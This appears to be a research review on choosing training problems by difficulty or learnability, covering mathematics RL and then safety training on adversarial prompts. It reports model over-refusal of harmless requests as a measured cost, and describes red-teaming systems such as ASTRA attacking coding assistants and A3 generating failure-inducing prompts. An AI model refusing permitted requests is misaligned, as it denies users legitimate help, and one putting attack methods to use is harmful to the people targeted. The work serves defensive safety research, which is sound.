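An agent that learns to navigate mazes can train on an unlimited supply of randomly generated mazes, called levels. Some levels have no route to the goal, and the agent does worst on those, so training it on its worst levels to make it robust would select impossible ones. Researchers therefore turned to "regret", the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. Regret is zero if the level is impossible. Researchers usually don't know the best possible score, so they approximate it.

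In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common approximations on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles, using 2,500 levels spread evenly across the range of success rates. One approximation did not correlate with learnability and the other correlated only weakly, so the robot spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

They replaced regret with learnability, p(1 − p), a formula from earlier work on training agents. By default, their method tests the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 updates before the method measures learnability again. Half of each training batch comes from the kept levels, and half is generated at random.

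To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained agent ten times on 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran each agent on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't distort the result. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success over the full set, but the agents trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels. In a standard maze game, most methods scored about the same on a hand-designed test, but the agents trained on learnable levels again did better on their worst levels.

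They also tried choosing the levels with the lowest success rates after removing every impossible level. This did as well as selecting by learnability on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test. The same rule performed poorly when they left the impossible levels in. So in this game, hardest-first selection failed because of the impossible levels, and the hardest solvable levels were as useful as the intermediate ones.

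### Dropping groups with identical rewards

DAPO uses the most basic filter for language models, which drops problems whose rollouts all earn the same reward and refills the batch with others. This dynamic sampling gives every update a full batch of informative problems, but the model still has to generate the rollouts that the filter discards.

Bae and colleagues tested this filter and several narrower ones. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on about 1,100 worked solutions. They then used GRPO on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each filter kept only problems whose current pass rate fell within a set range and refilled each step's batch to 16 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

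| Pass rates kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Below 0.6, including 0 | 25.8% |
| Above 0.4, including 1 | 23.8% |

Dropping only the uniform groups added one point, and narrowing the range to 0.3–0.7 added almost three more. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 39.6% without filtering, 39.9% without the uniform groups and 41.8% with the 0.3–0.7 range.

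Small differences in these averages are unreliable. One AIME question changes the 3B model's score on that test by about 3.3 points and its average across the five tests by about 0.7. Accuracy fell to 24.2% when Bae and colleagues removed only the problems that the model always solved, which is odd because those problems provide no training signal about correctness. The drop may be due to chance, or to the additional rewards for format and language, which can differ between correct answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the broader pattern, in which all five filters that removed both the easiest and the hardest problems beat plain GRPO, and all six that removed only one of these groups fell below it.

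The advantage also depended on measuring pass rates throughout training. When Bae and colleagues selected the 0.2–0.8 band only once, using the starting model's pass rates, accuracy was 26.3%, the same as with no filter. Using a larger model's pass rates gave 28.4%. When they tested the starting model on the batches chosen by the continuous filter, the later batches were harder for it than the earlier ones, so continuous filtering eventually selects problems that were hard at the start.

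### Faster training and better final models

A selection rule can make training faster without making the final model better. If two runs level off at the same accuracy, the faster one saves only time and compute. Researchers who report a speed-up don't always show that the final model also improved.

Foster and colleagues reported both. At each training step, their method LILO tries four times as many questions as it needs, with eight attempts each, and keeps those with the highest learnability. They compared GRPO, the older PPO, and VinePPO, a PPO variant that samples many extra rollouts, with and without LILO's way of choosing questions. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

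| Algorithm and training problems | Fewer steps to baseline's best score | Final test accuracy, baseline → LILO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 2.5× | 19.1% → 21.8% |
| PPO, GSM8K | 1.9× | 51.1% → 53.2% |
| VinePPO, MATH | 3.2× | 22.8% → 24.9% |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 3.3× | 53.2% → 55.9% |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 1.5× | 35.5% → 37.1% |

MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K grade-school problems, and ORZ57K a mixture from several sources. The gains in final accuracy are modest, between 1.6 and 2.7 points. The reduction in steps looks larger partly because accuracy rises slowly near the end of a run, so a method that is two points better can pass the baseline's best score long before the baseline reaches it.

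Counting steps also leaves out the time spent on extra sampling. In the PPO experiments, one step took 220 seconds without LILO and 280 with it, so 2.5 times fewer steps meant roughly half the training time. VinePPO already samples heavily, so LILO only increased its step time from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds. Bae and colleagues' 0.4–0.6 filter passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps, but it discarded so many problems that filling the batches could make training take longer overall.

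Zhang and colleagues reduced this computation with SPEED, a method that first generates four to eight rollouts per problem. It goes on to a full set of 24 only if the first few include both right and wrong answers. They measured how many hours models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters took to reach chosen accuracies on four benchmarks. In one run, the 7B model reached 45% on held-out problems in 3.6 hours, compared with 13.5 hours for the baseline. The speed-up averaged 3.3 times and ranged from 1.1 to 6.1. The early check saved time even when the baseline was DAPO, which already drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

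These results are about speed, and Zhang and colleagues left improving the model's peak accuracy to future work. Their preprint carries a notice that results may change, which applies to the speed-ups too.

Li and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a developer who can train on only a small set of problems. They used LearnAlign, which combines learnability and gradient similarity, to select 1,000 of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems for a 1.5B model. The model reached 77.5% accuracy after training on them, compared with 75.6% for 1,000 random problems and 77.0% for the full set. Without the learnability term, training on the selected problems was no better than training on random ones. With 2,000 problems, removing that term lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.7%.

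On a harder set of 17,000 problems, selection beat random choice by a wider margin. A 3B model trained on 1,000 selected problems averaged 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 34.8% for random problems and 44.9% for the full set. Selection and training took 11.3 hours on one GPU, while training on the full set took 42.3. But much of the advantage over random choice may come from gradient similarity. When learnability was left out of the selection method, the 3B model lost 1.8 points on each of two benchmarks and nothing on a third.

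### The case for the hardest problems

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on the problems with the lowest pass rates, which none of the experiments with LILO, SPEED or LearnAlign did. They sampled five answers to each GSM8K problem, ranked the problems by pass rate, and trained models with GRPO on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth around the median, or a random tenth. They kept the number of problems, rollouts and training steps the same in each case. They repeated the test on a puzzle about tracking objects that people swap, with ten answers per problem.

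| Task and model | Easiest | Around the median | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | +3.5 | +26.7 | +34.2 | +29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | +8.3 | +24.3 | +39.4 | +34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | +14.9 | +28.5 | +37.3 | +36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | +36.5 | +39.4 | +40.3 | +39.4 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −3.2 | +13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | +3.2 | +10.1 | +22.4 | +12.5 |
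| Swapped objects, Phi-4 | +29.6 | +28.8 | +32.8 | +28.8 |

The figures are changes in test accuracy, in percentage points. Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the best result in every row. On GSM8K, it beat the median group by 8 to 15 points for three of the four models, but its lead over random choice was only 1 to 5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started with much lower accuracy, the choice of problems made little difference as long as they weren't the easiest.

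Some of the evidence comes from small samples. The puzzle has 250 problems, half of them reserved for testing, so a tenth of the training half is about a dozen. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the group trained on hard problems improved on AIME 2025, a much harder test. They used 15 questions from it and counted one as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The hard group solved six, the original model five and the median group four. These differences are too small to support a conclusion about generalisation.

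The paper presents the result as advice for developers with a limited annotation budget. But measuring a problem's pass rate requires its correct answer. In these experiments, the whole pool needed answers before the hardest tenth could be selected, so the method reduced training but not annotation. Measuring pass rates also took more than 37,000 rollouts on GSM8K for each model, which the equal training budgets don't include.

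A second experiment separated problems with pass rates below 25% from the rest. Training on the low group gave accuracy on GSM8K 14 to 16 points higher than training on an equal number of the other problems. However, the low group includes problems that the model solves one time in five, whose learnability is 64% of the maximum. The result favours a range that includes many intermediate problems.

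Developers of some large models have also favoured hard problems. According to Foster and colleagues, training for the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 sampled each problem in proportion to its failure rate. This rule picks unsolved problems most often, but their learnability, p(1 − p), is zero because their pass rate p is zero. Multiplying learnability by the sampling rate shows that problems with a pass rate of one third contribute the most.

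### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group of researchers compared.

| Work | Tasks favoured | When measured | Tasks never solved | Held equal | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford and colleagues | Highest learnability | Every 50 updates | Only among the random half | Updates or compute time | Final success, worst levels |
| Bae and colleagues | Middle band | Every step | Dropped | Problems per step | Final accuracy and speed |
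| Foster and colleagues | Highest learnability | Every step | Score zero | Problems per step | Final accuracy and speed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any mixed result | Every step | Dropped | Rollouts per problem | Time to a target |
| Li and colleagues | Learnability and similarity | Once, after a warm-up | Score zero | Number of problems | Final accuracy |
| Pikus and colleagues | Lowest pass rate | Once, before training | Kept | Problems, rollouts, steps | Final accuracy |

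The median problem in a pool can have a pass rate far from one half. Pikus and colleagues measured how often a group of rollouts had mixed rewards during training. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of steps when training on the hardest problems, 25% on the median problems, 19% on random problems and 4% on the easiest. Almost every group would have been mixed if the median problems had stayed near a pass rate of one half, so the model either could already solve most of them reliably or soon learned to.

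The hardest problems were also more solvable than their measured pass rates suggest. Qwen3-4B had a pass rate below 25% on 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems, so the hardest tenth probably consisted mostly of problems it had failed five times out of five. If a problem's true pass rate is 0.2, the model will fail all five attempts a third of the time. As the model improved, it would have become able to solve more of these problems. Across all the models and selection rules, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy gains. Pikus and colleagues explain their result by the same mechanism that others use to argue for intermediate problems.

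The timing of selection also matters. A set chosen once at a pass rate of one half soon becomes too easy, while a set chosen once from harder problems can move into the useful range and stay there longer. This fits the one-parameter model, in which the best starting pass rate for a single selection is below one half, and the failure of the one-time filter that Bae and colleagues based on the starting model. LearnAlign is a partial exception because its one-time selection by learnability worked well, though only in combination with gradient similarity.

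These mathematics experiments did not test a filter that keeps hard problems, drops those the model never solves, and remeasures the model's success rate at every step. Bae and colleagues' filters that favoured hard problems all kept the unsolved ones, which took up places in the batch without helping the model learn. Rutherford and colleagues did remove impossible levels from the robot game, and there training on hard levels tied with training on intermediate ones. The evidence against training on tasks the model never solves is therefore much stronger than the evidence against training on hard tasks it occasionally solves.

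Some developers pick difficult examples by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text, which is unrelated to the pass rate. Li and colleagues compared 1,000 problems with high-perplexity solutions against 1,000 with middling ones. The high-perplexity set gave average scores about one point higher for both the 3B and 7B models, but LearnAlign beat it by about six points. A correct solution can be improbable because of its wording alone, so this comparison is weak evidence about pass rates.

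### What may not carry over to safety training

Adversarial prompts have a different spread of difficulty from mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, their 1.5B model never solved 34% of them and their 7B model never solved 26%. In Gupta and colleagues' sample of 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts, only five always produced a harmful answer. The hardest tenth of that sample would contain all 441 prompts with a harmful rate of at least 40%, plus 59 with rates just below that. Nearly all of these produced both harmful and harmless answers, so "hardest" and "intermediate" overlap far more in that sample than in a difficult set of mathematics problems.

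An adversarial prompt also always has a solution, unlike a maze with no exit, because the model could refuse. The closest equivalent to an impossible task is a harmless prompt that the judge mislabels as harmful, since training can succeed on it only by adding to over-refusal.

Models entering safety training have often been through a round of it already, and selection may help them less. Foster and colleagues tried LILO on a 1.5B model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on the same problems. They still found many questions with high learnability, but accuracy barely improved.

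Mathematics problems stay the same after a model learns to solve them, but attackers look for new prompts when old ones stop working. The attacks that a model meets after training will therefore differ from those in its training pool. This makes average accuracy on a fixed test, the usual measure in the mathematics experiments, a poor guide to how well a model will cope with new attacks. The worst-level test that Rutherford and colleagues used is closer to what a safety developer needs, and it revealed differences that average success had hidden. But its levels were random, whereas an attacker searches for weaknesses.

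The largest difference between safety training and training on mathematics is that a model can earn the full reward on every adversarial prompt by refusing them all, whereas declining to answer a mathematics problem earns nothing. A selection rule that speeds up training could therefore just make the model refuse everything sooner. Developers add harmless prompts to prevent this, and by the argument about mixed results, the most useful ones are those the model sometimes refuses.

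## Which prompts have worked best in safety training?

Training on adversarial prompts with higher harmful rates has lowered attack success more than training on randomly chosen ones, but it has also made models refuse more harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues found this when they trained two Llama models on the harder half of a pool of adversarial prompts and compared them with models trained on a random half. Most prompts in the harder half had intermediate harmful rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hardest prompts or the intermediate ones are more effective for training. A3, ASTRA and Yuvion VL also used training prompts chosen for their difficulty, but each changed other parts of the training at the same time.

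### Five versions of the same training

Gupta and colleagues used three judges, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, all models trained to classify harmful content. The eligible pool consisted of prompts with mixed results, 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each of these prompts, they picked one safe rollout at random as the SFT response and used it in every version of the training that included the prompt.

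They trained five versions, or arms, of each model:

- Hard used the eligible adversarial prompts, sorted from the highest p to the lowest.
- Random used the same prompts in random order.
- Control used ordinary harmless prompts and the model's own responses to them.
- Hard-Mixed alternated the Hard sequence with adversarially framed benign prompts.
- Random-Mixed alternated the Random sequence with the same benign prompts.

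Gupta and colleagues compared Hard and Random at the halfway point, because by the end of the sequence both would have trained on the same prompts. By then, on the 8B model, Hard had trained on the 1,194 prompts with the highest harmful rates, and Random on 1,194 chosen at random. The mixed arms had trained on the same adversarial prompts and an equal number of benign ones. All the arms trained only a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of weights added to the model.

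The table gives each model's ASR on held-out WildJailbreak prompts. It also gives the share of harmless prompts each model refused, separately for adversarially framed prompts from WildJailbreak and plain prompts from a related dataset, WildGuardMix.

| Arm | 8B: ASR | 8B: refused, framed benign | 8B: refused, plain benign | 3B: ASR | 3B: refused, framed benign | 3B: refused, plain benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
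| Original model | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Control, twice as many prompts | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

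Without benign prompts in the training data, the choice of adversarial prompts made little difference to safety. Training on either half brought the attack success rate down to between 1% and 3%, which left little room for better prompts to help. In both cases, the models also learned to refuse most prompts that looked like attacks, including about 80% to 90% of adversarially framed benign prompts. They refused a third or more of plain harmless prompts as well.

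Training on adversarial prompts caused this over-refusal. On the 8B model, refusal of adversarially framed benign prompts rose by 61 points in the Hard arm and 10 in the Control arm. On the 3B model, it rose by 76 points in the Hard arm and 3 in the Control arm, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the increase. The Random arm refused nearly as much as the Hard arm, so the prompts' harmful rates made little difference.

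The choice between the harder half and the random half mattered more when training also included benign prompts. The harder half gave an ASR of 5.1% on the 8B model, compared with 7.9% for the random half, and 3.4% compared with 6.8% on the 3B model. Models trained on the harder half also refused more adversarially framed benign prompts, by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B. Both differences also appeared on adversarial prompts from WildGuardMix, where the harder half gave an ASR of 2.9% on the 8B model, compared with 4.4% for the random half, and 1.8% compared with 3.8% on the 3B. The 8B model's ASR on that test was 3.2% before training, so training on the random half with benign prompts made it slightly less safe by that measure.

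With Hard-Mixed, the 8B model refused fewer plain harmless prompts than it did with Random-Mixed, while the 3B model refused more.

### Why benign prompts were needed, and which ones

Ordinary harmless questions do little to prevent over-refusal, because they look nothing like attacks and the model rarely refuses them. Gupta and colleagues therefore mixed in harmless questions framed as attacks. To handle both these and real attacks well, the model has to attend to what the user is asking for as well as how the request is worded.

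They sampled 3,000 such prompts from WildJailbreak and drew four rollouts for each. WildGuard alone labelled the refusals, since a refusal is easier to recognise than a harmful answer. They kept the prompts that the model answered at least once, about 91% of them, and used a randomly chosen answer to each as the training response.

This filter removed the benign prompts that the model handled worst. The 8B model refused in 17.5% of all these rollouts. It refused the discarded prompts, about 9% of the sample, every time, so they account for about half of all refusals. It refused the remaining prompts only about 9% of the time. Most of the benign half were therefore prompts that the original model already answered reliably.

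Benign prompts that the original model always answered could still teach the model something, because training on adversarial prompts makes refusals more common and the partly trained model may often refuse them. But Gupta and colleagues ranked only the harmful prompts by difficulty and didn't select among the benign ones. They also tried only one ratio, one benign prompt per adversarial prompt.

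The mixed models still refused 30% to 66% of the adversarially framed benign prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 14% to 22% for the original models. Jiang and colleagues reduced the refusal rate to 1.6% with the full WildJailbreak data, although they used a different model and also trained it on general instructions.

Training on harmless prompts alone also made the models less safe. Gupta and colleagues tested each arm on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. The original 8B model answered 1.1% of them harmfully. In the Control arm, which used only harmless prompts, the share was 6.8% at the first comparison point and 8.1% after twice as many prompts. For the 3B model, it rose from 8.0% to 10.6% and then 16.6%. In the mixed arms the share never exceeded 1.7%, so the adversarial prompts more than made up for this loss of safety.

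### Are the extra refusals worth it?

On the 8B model with benign prompts mixed in, choosing the harder half prevents 2.8 harmful answers per hundred attacks and adds 19 refusals per hundred adversarially framed benign requests. If the model receives equal numbers of attacks and such benign requests, that is about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented, compared with about four for the 3B model. With ten such benign requests for every attack, the 8B figure would be nearly 70.

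A developer could also lower ASR by keeping the random half and using fewer benign prompts, so the harder half is useful only if it leads to fewer refusals of benign prompts at the same ASR. The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose a developer sends each request at random to either the Random or the Random-Mixed version of the 8B model. Sending 58% of requests to the Random version would give an ASR of 5.1%, the same as Hard-Mixed, but the combination would refuse 58% of adversarially framed benign prompts, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. The same calculation for the 3B model gives refusal rates of 75% for the combination and 66% for Hard-Mixed.

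Hard-Mixed is ahead by only two to three points on the WildGuardMix tests, but it is ahead in all four comparisons, which suggests that the harder prompts improved the trade-off as well as shifting it towards safety. A single model trained on random adversarial prompts and a smaller share of benign ones might do better than the two-model combination, but Gupta and colleagues didn't train one.

They suggest that the random half caused fewer refusals because it included milder adversarial prompts, which may teach finer distinctions. Another possible explanation is that harder prompts train the model more strongly. In the one-parameter model of SFT, the push towards the safe answer is proportional to p. If we take the midpoint of each band of harmful rates, average p on the 8B model was about 0.38 in the harder half and 0.21 in the random half. The harder half would then push towards refusal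 nearly twice as strongly, while the benign prompts pushed against it equally in both arms.

These explanations lead to different advice. If milder prompts teach distinctions, a developer should keep some of them. If the difference is only one of strength, a smaller number of hard prompts could give the same result as a large random set and save training time. Comparing the two arms at points where their ASR is equal would help distinguish between the explanations.

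### Hardest or intermediate?

"Hardest half" is a misleading name for the prompts that the Hard arm trained on, because some of them rarely draw a harmful answer. On the 8B model, the half includes prompts with a harmful rate as low as about 0.094, or 6 harmful rollouts out of 64.

| Harmful rate p | Harder half, 8B | Harder half, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 115 | 116 |
| 20–80% | 691 | 847 |
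| 10–20% | 339 | 281 |
| Below 10% | 49 | 0 |
| Total | 1,194 | 1,244 |

More than half of the prompts on the 8B model, and about two thirds on the 3B, have success rates between 20% and 80%, which makes them intermediate by any ordinary definition.

Selecting by learnability would have produced almost the same set. A prompt with a p of 0.906 has the same learnability as one with a p of 0.094, so ranking the 8B pool by learnability would only replace prompts above roughly 0.91 with prompts just below 0.094. Only 115 prompts have a p of 0.8 or more, so the two selections share at least 1,079 of their 1,194 prompts, or 90%. On the 3B model, they share at least 91%.

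In effect, this experiment compared prompts that often succeed with a selection diluted by prompts that almost never do. About 31% of the prompts in the eligible 8B pool had a harmful rate below 5%, and the Random arm would have included a proportionate share of them. The Random arm's average learnability was about 0.11, compared with 0.18 in the Hard arm. People who favor training on the hardest prompts and people who favor intermediate ones would both have predicted that the Hard arm would reduce ASR more.

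A proper test needs groups of equal size from the top and the middle of the range. The 5,000-prompt sample is small for this, with 115 prompts at 80% or above and 197 between 40% and 60%. If the sample is representative, WildJailbreak's full adversarial harmful partition of 82,728 prompts contains about 1,900 in the top band and 3,300 in the middle one. A first pass over the partition with eight rollouts per prompt would take about 660,000 rollouts, roughly twice the number Gupta and colleagues used.

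The test would also need to check the training responses for the hardest prompts. If the judges miss 5% of harmful answers and never flag a safe one, about one in 180 of the rollouts labelled safe is harmful for a prompt that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time. For a prompt that draws one 90% of the time, nearly a third are harmful. SFT would then train the model to give those harmful answers. The low ASR in the Hard arm suggests that this wasn't a serious problem overall, but it could matter for a set of only the hardest prompts.

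### Order, chance and the halfway cutoff

The Hard arm differed from the Random arm in both the order and difficulty of its prompts. Its hardest prompts came early, when the learning rate was near its highest, and its last 388 adversarial prompts before the comparison all had harmful rates below 20%. The Random arm mixed easy and hard prompts throughout. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from order. Shuffling the harder half before training would have ruled this out.

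Gupta and colleagues also list a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Repeated runs with different seeds would show how much the results vary by chance, but the Control arm gives a rough idea. On the 3B model, its ASR fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on only harmless prompts, then rose to 15.7% with further training. Those changes are larger than the 2.8- and 3.4-point gaps between the mixed arms. Chance still isn't the most likely explanation for the gaps, because ASR probably varies less near 5% and the harder half did better on both models and both adversarial test sets. However, both models belong to the same family and used the same sample of prompts, so they aren't two independent trials.

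The difference in refusals is too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of test prompts. The published percentages for WildJailbreak's adversarially framed benign prompts are all consistent with a test set of 210 prompts. If that is the size, the 8B Hard-Mixed model refused 103 of them and the 8B Random-Mixed model refused 63. The standard error of that 19-point difference is about 5 points. This error doesn't include variation between training runs, which only more seeds could measure.

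Gupta and colleagues decided to compare the arms at the halfway point after they had looked at the distribution of harmful rates. They argue that the easier half adds little, since 76% of its prompts on the 8B model had at most three harmful rollouts out of 64. That reason is sensible, and they acknowledge the problem with choosing the point after seeing the rates. A curve of results over the whole run would show whether the advantage depends on where they stopped.

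### Training on the worst tenth

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) use a much stricter selection as a point of comparison in *A3*, which describes an AI agent that fixes safety failures automatically. The agent starts from one example of bad behaviour, invents categories of prompts likely to cause similar behaviour, and fine-tunes the target model on them. For each category it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 benign ones. It then adjusts the training settings and the weight of each category over many rounds, aiming for a failure rate below 5% with as little over-refusal as possible.

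One of the failures was a model's weakness to prompts that combine several simple attacks. For comparison, Zhang, Sleight and Benton used a separate tool, Bloom, to generate ten times as many prompts as they needed. They kept the 10% that drew the most misaligned responses, rewrote the responses to be safe, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the result.

| Test set | Harmful prompts that caused a failure | Benign prompts handled too defensively |
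|---|---|---|
| Similar to A3's training prompts | 19% | 8.3% |
| Different categories of prompt | 12.7% | 0.9% |

Selecting the worst tenth therefore missed the 5% goal on both tests, but the selection wasn't necessarily at fault. A3 generated new prompts in response to earlier results, which Bloom doesn't do by default, and it also searched for better weights and settings. The first test set favoured A3 because it came from the same categories as A3's training prompts. Training the same way on a random tenth of the Bloom prompts would have shown whether choosing the worst ones helped or hurt, but the comparison didn't include this.

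The prompts may not have been ranked by p either. "Most misaligned" suggests a ranking by how bad the responses were, in which case a prompt that occasionally draws a terrible answer could outrank one that usually draws a mildly bad one.

In their other comparison, Zhang, Sleight and Benton tuned the share of harmful prompts. They mixed harmful and benign prompts at random, with harmful shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and added general training data to each mixture. Gupta and colleagues tested only all-adversarial training and an even split, so they couldn't show how over-refusal changes between those two shares. Settings chosen for one model may fail on another. When Zhang, Sleight and Benton used the Qwen settings for a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%.

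### Prompts that judges disagree about

Difficulty can also mean that it is hard to tell whether a response is safe. *ASTRA* (Xu, Shen et al., 2025) describes a system that attacks AI coding assistants and uses the successful attacks for training. The system first runs prompts through several strong language models, specially defended models and tools that check code for security flaws. It then selects "boundary cases", which some of these classify as safe and others as unsafe, and tries them on the target model.

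Half of the panel may object to a prompt that makes a particular target model produce insecure code every time, so a boundary case isn't necessarily an intermediate prompt. Learnability depends on how consistently the target model fails, which disagreement among the panel doesn't measure. ASTRA adds successful attacks to the training data without ranking them by success rate.

The abstract claims that ASTRA's test cases lead to 17% more effective alignment training, but no experiment in the paper reports that figure. The closest experiment uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety policies before it answers. Adding a wider range of coding tasks to the training data increased the share of secure code the model wrote. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the variety of the tasks, so the result is about the range of prompts rather than their difficulty.

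Their comparison of defences is more informative about over-refusal. On secure coding tasks, a separate filter model refused 46% of completely harmless requests. A model trained with circuit breakers, a method that scrambles the output when it detects an unsafe request, refused 58%. The model trained with deliberative alignment refused none, and attacks on it succeeded 13% to 17% of the time across three types of task. It could respond to a risky coding request by writing secure code, so it had less need to refuse. The safe responses in Gupta and colleagues' experiment were presumably mostly refusals, which would make over-refusal more likely however they chose the prompts.

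Xu and colleagues also describe a way of choosing the benign examples. They first train the model only on security examples and measure how much this lowers its probability of giving the right answer to each ordinary coding task. They then add the tasks with the largest drops to the training data, so the benign half consists of the tasks that safety training harmed most. Gupta and colleagues sampled theirs at random. Xu and colleagues don't test this step separately, so its benefit is unknown.

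Measured difficulty can mislead as a model becomes safer. When their small judge model assessed code from the deliberatively aligned model, its precision was 20%, so four out of five responses it flagged were secure. The aligned model often fixed flaws in subtle ways that the judge missed. Ranking prompts by harmful rate with that judge would favour prompts on which the aligned model had already learned to write secure code in unfamiliar ways.

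### Prompts with inconsistent rewards

Alibaba's work on content moderation comes closest to using the middle-band rule directly. In *Yuvion VL*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify harmful images and text, including material disguised to get past moderation. Before reinforcement learning, they had their model answer each prompt five times and kept the prompts whose answers earned inconsistent rewards, because they reasoned that the model was least certain about those.

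They compared three versions of the training:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full set | 63.2% |
| Prompts with inconsistent rewards | 62.4% |
| The same prompts, from medium to high inconsistency | 63.5% |

The selected prompts made up only 6% of the full set, but the experiment did not compare them with a random sample of the same size. If the full set contains many near-duplicates or many prompts that the model already answers correctly, a random sample might also have come close to 63%. The experiment also lacked a comparison group of prompts that the model usually gets wrong. It therefore shows that a small selected set can match the full one in this task, but not that inconsistency was the right basis for selection.

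Qiu, Xu and colleagues also use "high difficulty" in an unusual way, for prompts with a reward inconsistency above 80%, but they give no formula for inconsistency. If each reward is pass or fail and inconsistency means variance as a share of its maximum, five answers that split 4 to 1 would score 64%, and a 3 to 2 split would score 96%. The "high difficulty" prompts would then be those with success rates closest to one half, and a prompt that the model failed four times out of five would count as medium. This is only one possible reading, because some of the rewards were graded scores.

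Another experiment in the same work compared selected images with random ones. During an earlier stage of training, the model learned to distinguish images by comparing similar ones side by side. For this stage, Qiu, Xu and colleagues chose images from categories that the model tended to confuse, and kept those for which it gave the right and wrong labels nearly equal probability. When they used random images instead, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.3% on a test of fine-grained recognition and from 70.2% to 65.1% on a test of visual reasoning. This supports choosing examples the model is undecided about over choosing at random. However, the experiment didn't compare these examples with images that the model confidently mislabels, and neither test involved harmful requests.

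Unlike a chatbot under attack, a moderation model labels harmful content and doesn't need to refuse, so the over-refusal that Gupta and colleagues measured would appear as harmless content wrongly labelled harmful. A single accuracy figure combines those errors with missed violations. The gain from ordering the prompts (62.4% to 63.5%) is also hard to interpret, because the scoring became stricter when training moved on to the more inconsistent prompts.

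## Does it help to start with easier prompts or weaker attacks?

Moving from easier to harder examples made DPO safety training more effective in a 2026 test on three model families, but the order accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The most effective version also trained less on the hardest examples in each stage and twice replaced the reference model that DPO uses for comparison. Curricula for adversarial training come from work on image classifiers, where starting with weak attacks did not reliably help on its own.

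### Weaker attacks first

An image classifier can mislabel a photograph after changes to its pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual way to find such changes, shifts every pixel slightly at each step in the direction that increases the classifier's error, within a fixed limit on the total change. More steps generally make a stronger attack. Standard adversarial training attacks the current classifier throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images.

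Cai, Du and colleagues argued in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) that using a strong attack from the start makes a classifier overfit to that attack. In one of their runs, a classifier trained this way on a ten-step attack had 88% accuracy against that attack but only 9% against a 50-step attack. Their curriculum begins with unaltered images. They add one step to the attack each time accuracy goes ten passes through the data without improving, up to a maximum of seven or ten steps, depending on the dataset.

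The curriculum caused two problems. First, classifiers lost resistance to weaker attacks they had trained on earlier. After training on seven-step attacks, one classifier resisted the six-step attack on almost every image, but after it went on to train on nine-step attacks, it resisted the six-step attack on fewer than 10%. Cai and colleagues therefore included attacks of every strength used so far in each training batch. Second, the classifiers failed against attacks stronger than any they had trained on. To counter this, Cai and colleagues rounded each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct images to choose from.

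The table gives results for one network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack in the test.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack throughout | 46.2% | 40.4% |
| Curriculum | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Strong attack throughout, with rounding | 47.0% | 61.9% |
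| Curriculum, with rounding | 61.3% | 67.8% |
| Mixed batches, with rounding | 35.3% | 41.9% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches, with rounding | 69.3% | 74.6% |

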